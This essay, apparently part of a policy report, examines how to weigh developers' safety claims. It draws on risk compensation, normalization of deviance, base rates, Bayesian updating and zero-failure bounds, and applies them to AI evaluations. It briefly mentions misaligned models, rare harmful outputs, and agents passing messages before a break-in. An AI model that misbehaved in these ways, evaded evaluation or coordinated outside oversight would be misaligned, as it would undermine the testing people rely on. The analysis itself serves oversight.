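In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment the government began requiring in the 1960s, such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Peltzman thought that drivers who felt better protected would drive faster and less carefully. He fitted a statistical model to data from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers, and projected what the death rate would have been without the rules. The actual death rate was no lower than the projection. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying, which is consistent with drivers having become more reckless.

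His estimate of a complete offset is weakly supported. He extrapolated it from a model fitted to 19 yearly figures, and the pattern among pedestrians did not appear when he compared states.

Later studies have found that riskier driving offsets anywhere from almost none to all of the benefit of car safety devices. In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws across the American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted antilock brakes to part of its fleet. Over three years those taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and observers posing as passengers reported that drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply. In 2006 Clifford Winston and colleagues found that air bags and antilock brakes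 had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, which they attributed to faster driving.

That last result may be consistent with the 11% cut in drivers' deaths that Kahane measured for air bags, because his method measures only the protection an air bag gives once a crash happens. He compared drivers who had an air bag with passengers who did not, in the same crashes. If air bags made people drive worse, the extra crashes would kill more drivers and more passengers, and the ratio between them would hardly change, so his method cannot detect Peltzman's effect.

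Complete offsets are probably rare, and partial ones depend on the device. Drivers have a reason to drive differently with antilock brakes because they expect the brakes to help them every day, whereas a seat belt matters only in a crash. A system that does most of the driving would probably change behaviour more than either. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who only supervise a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening. They cite an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was not watching the road.

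When a safety measure changes people's behaviour, it may protect them better in each accident while total harm stays level, or it may lead to harm among people it does not protect. The safety lamp followed the first pattern, as mine owners used it to open seams too gassy for candles. Pedestrians would be harmed in the second way if drivers in safer cars took more risks. The harder OxyContin tablet also followed the second pattern, as some users switched to heroin, a more dangerous drug.

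### Warning signs that become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, but on the second flight, in 1981, it eroded one. Engineers investigated, calculated that the ring could lose much more material before it failed, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When erosion happened again, it was within what they now expected. By 1985 they had accepted damage that would have alarmed them in 1981, and they had documented each step.

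Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the rings might not seal in the cold. By then, the people who wanted to stop had to prove that the flight was unsafe. The 24 earlier safe flights counted heavily against them, although such a run is weak evidence of safety. Even if one launch in 25 ended in disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 38% of the time.

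In her account, the engineers and managers who authorized the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Their mistake came from how the organization had processed its own evidence, not from hiding what it knew. The pattern continued after the first accident. Investigators of the 2003 loss of Columbia found that insulating foam had broken off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

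Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They trace the drift to four mechanisms: pressure to deliver, reassurance from past success, internal divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They illustrate these with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, then argue that AI companies have all four at once. In their account, competition pushes companies to release products sooner, companies treat an uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe, safety teams may lack the power to stop a product, and companies write and enforce their own rules.

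Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They write that the cases "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". *Late lessons from early warnings* has the same limitation. Many organizations have presumably relaxed a rule after a run of good luck and never had an accident, but those cases don't get detailed investigations. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry it covered, but that shows only that drift is common, not how often it leads to accidents.

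Kroll and colleagues list normalization as one of six "unlearned lessons", along with others such as permanent rushing, cultures that punish bad news, and the habit of blaming whoever was operating the machine. They think much of the AI safety field focuses too much on the model and too little on the organization around it. In their most telling example, the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank badly. The bank responded by changing the test's assumptions. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

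Both papers rely mainly on analogy, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. Safety researchers leaving and companies rewriting their policies would fit normalization, but also organizations that are learning. Barkett and colleagues propose that outsiders could tell the two apart by checking whether a company's policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or its competitors' actions, which would suggest drift.

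In 2026, Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause, and new safety evidence when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Two cases are too few to show whether competition or new evidence more often explains such changes, but the companies publish their old policies, so researchers could classify every revision to find out. OpenAI seems to have missed the signs before the Hugging Face break-in for a different reason, which is that warnings did not reach people who understood them.

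### Better tests or better incentives

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap between claims and outcomes. The causes are easier to tell apart by what would fix each one.

Better testing removes most of the error from selection, because retesting a winner on fresh data gives a result that selection hasn't inflated. If the new test takes place among ordinary users, it also deals with the difference between test and use. Sincere optimism matters less once there is a measurement, although optimists still choose what to measure. To capture changed behaviour, a trial has to run in normal conditions long enough for people to adapt, and it has to count harm to bystanders. Even then, because a trial of a tablet doesn't include heroin dealers, it may miss a reaction as large as the one that followed the reformulated OxyContin.

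Testing does much less to prevent deliberate misstatement or the gradual acceptance of warning signs. Volkswagen's rigged cars passed their emissions tests. Challenger's engineers had years of data on damaged O-rings, and more data would have made them more used to the damage. Drug companies run technically sound trials that still favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. In these cases it matters who bears the consequences of a wrong claim and whether someone outside the chain of command can stop a launch.

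Incentives are easy to get wrong, however. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wanted financial, professional or even criminal penalties for forecasters whose errors are consistent or foreseeable. If Eliasson and Fosgerau are right, penalizing every overrun would also punish honest forecasters whose estimates happened to be too low, and encourage them to pad future estimates. Judging forecasters on all their estimates would be fairer, but the true costs of unbuilt projects are never known.

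AI developers do not have that excuse, because they have results for the versions they reject. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Either rule would reduce the benefit of entering 27 versions, and publishing every score would let readers work out how much of the winner's lead was luck.

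## How to weigh a new claim given the record

Few buyers see the versions of a product that its developer rejected. Buyers usually have the developer's claim, the developer's evidence for it, and some knowledge of how other people's claims turned out. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine evidence about one case with the record of similar cases.

### Correcting a forecast with the record

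Kahneman and Tversky distinguish case data, which describe the thing at hand, from base-rate data, which describe how similar things turned out. For a publisher considering a novel, the plot and the author are case data, and the sales of other novels are base-rate data. People rely mostly on case data, as the students did when they misjudged their thesis dates. Kahneman and Tversky propose a correction in five steps: choose a reference class, find the spread of outcomes in it, make an estimate from the case data, judge how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and move the estimate towards the class average, further if such estimates predict poorly.

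In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor thinks he could pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so they convert 80% to a score that runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

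The same calculation works for a projected benefit. Suppose a company expects its braking system to cut crashes by 40%, similar systems have cut them by 15% on average, and such projections score 0.4. The corrected figure is 15 + 0.4 × (40 − 15) = 25%. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion because nobody had tested it systematically.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed privately that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess. The team carried on, took eight years, and produced a curriculum that hardly anyone used.

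Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a budgeting method called reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004. Of 172 finished road projects, 80% had overrun by no more than 32%, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending adds 32% to the estimate. For rail the figure is 57%. The promoters of an Edinburgh tram line had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers who added 57% instead got £400 million. In 2014 the city opened a single shortened line, built from parts of two planned ones, at a cost of £776 million. The routes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the reviewers' concern about the budget was justified.

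### Which past claims resemble an AI safety claim

Choosing a reference class is much harder for an AI safety claim than for a claim about a road. Averaging the rates from every field doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which studies the reader happens to know. Five of 101 promising laboratory findings led to a licensed treatment, 59% of the famous clinical claims that Ioannidis could check held up, and so did three of the eight AI products with a usable outside test. These rates average 34%, but adding the 83% from Costa and colleagues' later sample raises the average to 46%.

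These rates also measure different things. The first counts untested findings as failures, the second leaves them out, and the third covers products that somebody thought worth testing. The energy savings from Michigan's insulated homes were at most 0.4 times the projection, so that claim fell short by the strict standard. The 0.4 compares actual savings with projected savings and is not the share of insulation claims that held.

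The philosopher Levi (2010), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes base rates that someone may adopt as a probability from those that someone must adopt. He also allows probability judgments to be indeterminate. This view suits AI safety, where several reference classes are defensible and none is required. Four features help in choosing among them.

| Claim | Claimant's incentives | How soon errors show | How rare the harm is | Independent testing before use |
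|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug works | sales, but a failed trial can block them | months or years | common enough to count | compulsory trials, usually run by the company and reviewed by a regulator |
| An airliner's systems are safe | sales, but crashes can ground the fleet | a few years | extremely rare | certification, with much of the work done by the maker |
| A reactor will not melt | sales, often with limited liability | decades | extremely rare | review of the calculation, but no test of the rate |
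| A carbon project cuts emissions | payment for each projected ton | often never | not a rare event | an auditor's check of the estimate |
| A narrow AI product is accurate | sales | months, if customers keep records | errors are common | seldom |
| A frontier model rarely misbehaves in ordinary use | sales and reputation | days to months | common enough to count | some, on the company's terms |
| A frontier model will not cause a catastrophe | sales, investment and fewer restrictions | perhaps only when it happens | has never happened | some, on the company's terms |

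The claims in the last two rows belong in different classes, although one system card may contain both. Claims about ordinary misbehaviour resemble those for narrow AI products, so three in eight is a usable but shaky starting point. Claims about catastrophe are closest to those for reactors. The 1975 reactor estimate was probably several times too low, even though its analysts had measured failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for the events that would lead to an AI catastrophe.

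Developers' advance claims have held up best for airliners, but an AI developer can fairly cite that record only for a product that also changes gradually and whose failures show up quickly.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each new piece of evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

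In a hypothetical set of 2,000 AI products, half are as safe as their developers would like to claim. The prior, meaning the probability that a product is that safe before any evidence about it, is 50%. If developers make the safety claim for 95% of the safe products and 70% of the others, they make 950 true claims and 700 false ones. Someone who hears the claim and knows nothing else about the product should give it a 58% probability of being true (950 ÷ 1,650).

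An outside group then tests all 1,650 products. Products pass 90% of the time when the claim about them is true and 20% of the time when it is false. So 855 products with true claims and 140 with false ones pass, and the probability that a passing product's claim is true rises to 855 ÷ 995, or 86%. For a product that fails, the probability drops to about 15%.

| Change to the example | After the claim | After a passed test |
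|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 86% |
| Prior of 10% | 13% | 40% |
| Prior of 80% | 84% | 96% |
| Developers make the claim 95% of the time, true or not | 50% | 82% |
| Developers make a false claim only 20% of the time | 83% | 96% |
| Products that don't fit the claim pass the test 70% of the time | 58% | 64% |
| The developer commissions five tests and publishes only a pass | 58% | 67% |

In the original example, the claim adds 8 percentage points and the test adds 28. The claim adds little because most developers would make it whether or not it was true, even if none of them lied. Nobody has measured how often developers stay silent when a claim would be false. For a released frontier model, the claim may give almost no useful information, because a company that has decided to release a model will nearly always call the remaining risk acceptable.

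Later test results also deserve less weight than the first if the tests share a weakness. Suppose a claim that has passed one test has an 86% chance of being true. A second, independent pass would raise that to 96%. But if both tests use the same simulator, the second can miss the same faults as the first. If 80% of the false claims that passed once pass again, compared with 95% of the true ones, the second pass raises the probability only to 88%. The reactor designer who added a third pump on the same electrical panel had the same problem, because one electrical fault could stop all the pumps.

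### What a clean record proves

Developers often support a claim with a record of tests or miles without an accident. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, as with the 1-in-1,000 side effect in a trial of 3,000 patients, so

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

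Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a rule for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Dividing 3 by the number of operations gives the approximate upper limit of the complication rate, with 95% confidence. The rule works for more than about 30 operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can say with 95% confidence that the complication rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm.

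The bound is a ceiling, not a best estimate. Drug regulators apply the rule to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

Claims about the safety of a new AI model are hard to weigh because safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

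| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) ran million-sample evaluations on school mathematics problems. Even when a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million. The bound would have been about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, but the calculation used a stricter level. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure rate could produce many failures.

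Researchers can estimate the risk of failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the set of queries grows, so they extend the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

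In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly undo a model's safety training so that it fails often enough to measure, then use the results to calculate the original model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Doing so could otherwise take hundreds of thousands of runs. Like the near-miss totals for reactors, both methods cover only failures that somebody thought to look for.

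How reassuring a clean test is also depends on whether an AI agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent fails ten times at each. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 9% at each step. At that rate, an agent that returns to the start after every failure needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, and its chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts. Agents that leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, may be closer to the second case.

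A clean record also loses much of its value when the product changes. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running as long again. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another million without failure is about 1 in 1,000. A repair may add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time. A new AI model is a much larger change than a repair. Its predecessor's record counts only as far as the two models are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed.

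An upper bound can be too pessimistic when other evidence is available. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining a clean record with everything else one knows. If many comparable products fail about once in 10,000 uses, 300 clean trials should leave the estimate near 1 in 10,000, though 3 ÷ *n* gives a bound of 1 in 100. This is good advice when the failure rates of similar products are well measured, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the resulting estimate mostly reflects what the observer already believed.

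### Objections to relying on past claims

Kahneman and Tversky found that people deeply involved in a problem tend to see it as unique and so neglect base rates. This may apply to AI developers who would say their technology is unlike anything before it. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that development costs in two industries may have little in common, but the percentages by which projects exceed their budgets are easier to compare because they reflect how realistic planners are. Similarly, a drug and a language model carry different risks, but for both one can ask how far the result fell short of what the maker said. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) would let planners reduce the standard correction for their own project only if objective evidence justified it.

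The objection is still partly right, since Flyvbjerg concedes that comparable cases are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies and that past cases may not predict an unprecedented outcome. But failing to find comparable cases is a reason to be more uncertain, not to accept the developer's figure. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside them more than 25% of the time. They also report some evidence that the less people knew, the more overconfident they were.

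Developers can also say that they know their products best, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agree in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI companies have the fullest information about their models. But that knowledge helps outsiders only if it affects what the developer says. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that AI companies need not share the motives of oil or tobacco firms. They also think that even honest developers cannot fully understand such a fast-spreading technology on their own.

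A third defence is that companies can correct AI products after release. This is a real advantage, as Epic's second sepsis model shows. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. In tests of one command-and-control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Correction therefore works better on common errors than on the rare faults that could cause a disaster.

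Some harms also spread faster than people can repair them. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, likewise cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

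The strongest objection is that discounting every claim gives up real benefits. If a true claim goes unheeded, people lose whatever the product would have done for them. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. How much belief is enough therefore depends on what a mistake would cost:

use the product if the odds that the claim is true exceed loss if false ÷ benefit if true.

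If a claim has a 58% chance of being true, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, so the product is worth using if the possible loss is less than 1.4 times the benefit. At 86%, the odds are about 6 to 1, so the loss can be up to about six times the benefit. Of the 100 claims in the worked example, 58 are true and 42 are false. If each true claim brings a benefit of 1 and each false claim a loss of 3, accepting all of them gives 58 − 3 × 42, a net loss of 68, and rejecting all of them gives zero. Accepting only those that pass the outside test gives about 52 − 3 × 8.4, a net gain of 27. The test keeps most of the benefit that rejecting every claim would lose, though six true claims fail it.

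A buyer can accept a photo-sorting program on its maker's word because little is lost if the claim is false. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, the loss may be thousands of times the benefit, and then even a 96% chance that the safety claim is true is far from enough. Regulators also have options between accepting a claim outright and rejecting it. American pesticide rules, for example, allow conditional registrations and emergency exemptions, and regulators re-evaluate products as evidence accumulates.

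### What should raise belief

A claim deserves more belief if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. "Fewer than one in 10,000 conversations of this kind will produce working instructions, measured by this method over the next six months" meets that definition, while "We take safety seriously" does not. Being specific does not in itself make a claim more likely to be true, but it makes a false claim much easier to catch. A developer therefore risks more by making a specific claim, which makes the claim better evidence.

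In a paper, Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust planes because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because manufacturers advertise safety. The paper made ten recommendations, including outside audits, organised attempts to make systems misbehave (red teaming), rewards for people who find flaws, and shared incident reports.

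Companies have adopted some of these proposals much more fully than others. Red teaming is now routine, but outside reviews still happen on the companies' terms. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a non-profit to promote independent audits. The paper's hardware proposals, such as measuring exactly how much computing power a project uses, seem to have made the least progress.

Outside access can turn a test that 70% of false claims pass into one that only 20% pass. In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers "trust but verify", using developers' expertise but having others check their claims. They cite a 2024 index that gave major developers an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models after release. Companies' terms of service often forbid the research that could fill these gaps. More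 than 350 researchers and advocates therefore signed a letter asking for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from bans and lawsuits.

California adopted part of this approach in a law passed in September 2025. The law's incident-reporting requirement did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but the law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives some protection to employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a large AI company. It does not require outside audits.

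A developer that would have to pay for a false claim has a stronger reason not to make one. If liability cut the share of false claims that developers make from 70% to 40%, the claim alone would raise the probability in the worked example from 50% to 70%, and a passed test would raise it to 91%. Lawsuits can make companies pay, but often too late. American tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to payments estimated at $200 billion or more over 25 years, decades after research had linked smoking to lung cancer.

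Insurance can put a price on a claim before any harm occurs, as India's liability law did for reactor vendors. Suppose a developer says that a $10 billion accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The average yearly loss would be $10,000. If no insurer will cover the accident for less than $5 million a year, insurers either believe the risk is far higher or are too unsure to rely on the estimate. Either explanation should lower an outsider's confidence in the claim, though neither proves the developer wrong. Insurance works less well for the worst disasters, because policies have limits and no company could pay for harm that exceeds its own assets plus its insurer's.

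A scored record of past claims should also raise belief in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini use a rule for someone with no other knowledge, in which the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* tries is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A developer whose first four claims all held would have a 5 in 6 chance of being right on the fifth, and one whose first ten all held would have an 11 in 12 chance on the next. The claims have to be of the same kind, so a company's record of publishing reports on time is little evidence that its models are safe.

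Scoring may also improve the claims. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were the one clear exception Kahneman and Tversky found to the overconfidence of experts. The temperature fell within their stated ranges about as often as they said it would, because the same patterns recur and forecasters soon learn what happened. AI developers could get similar practice by publishing numerical forecasts of how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, then reporting the measured rate a month later.
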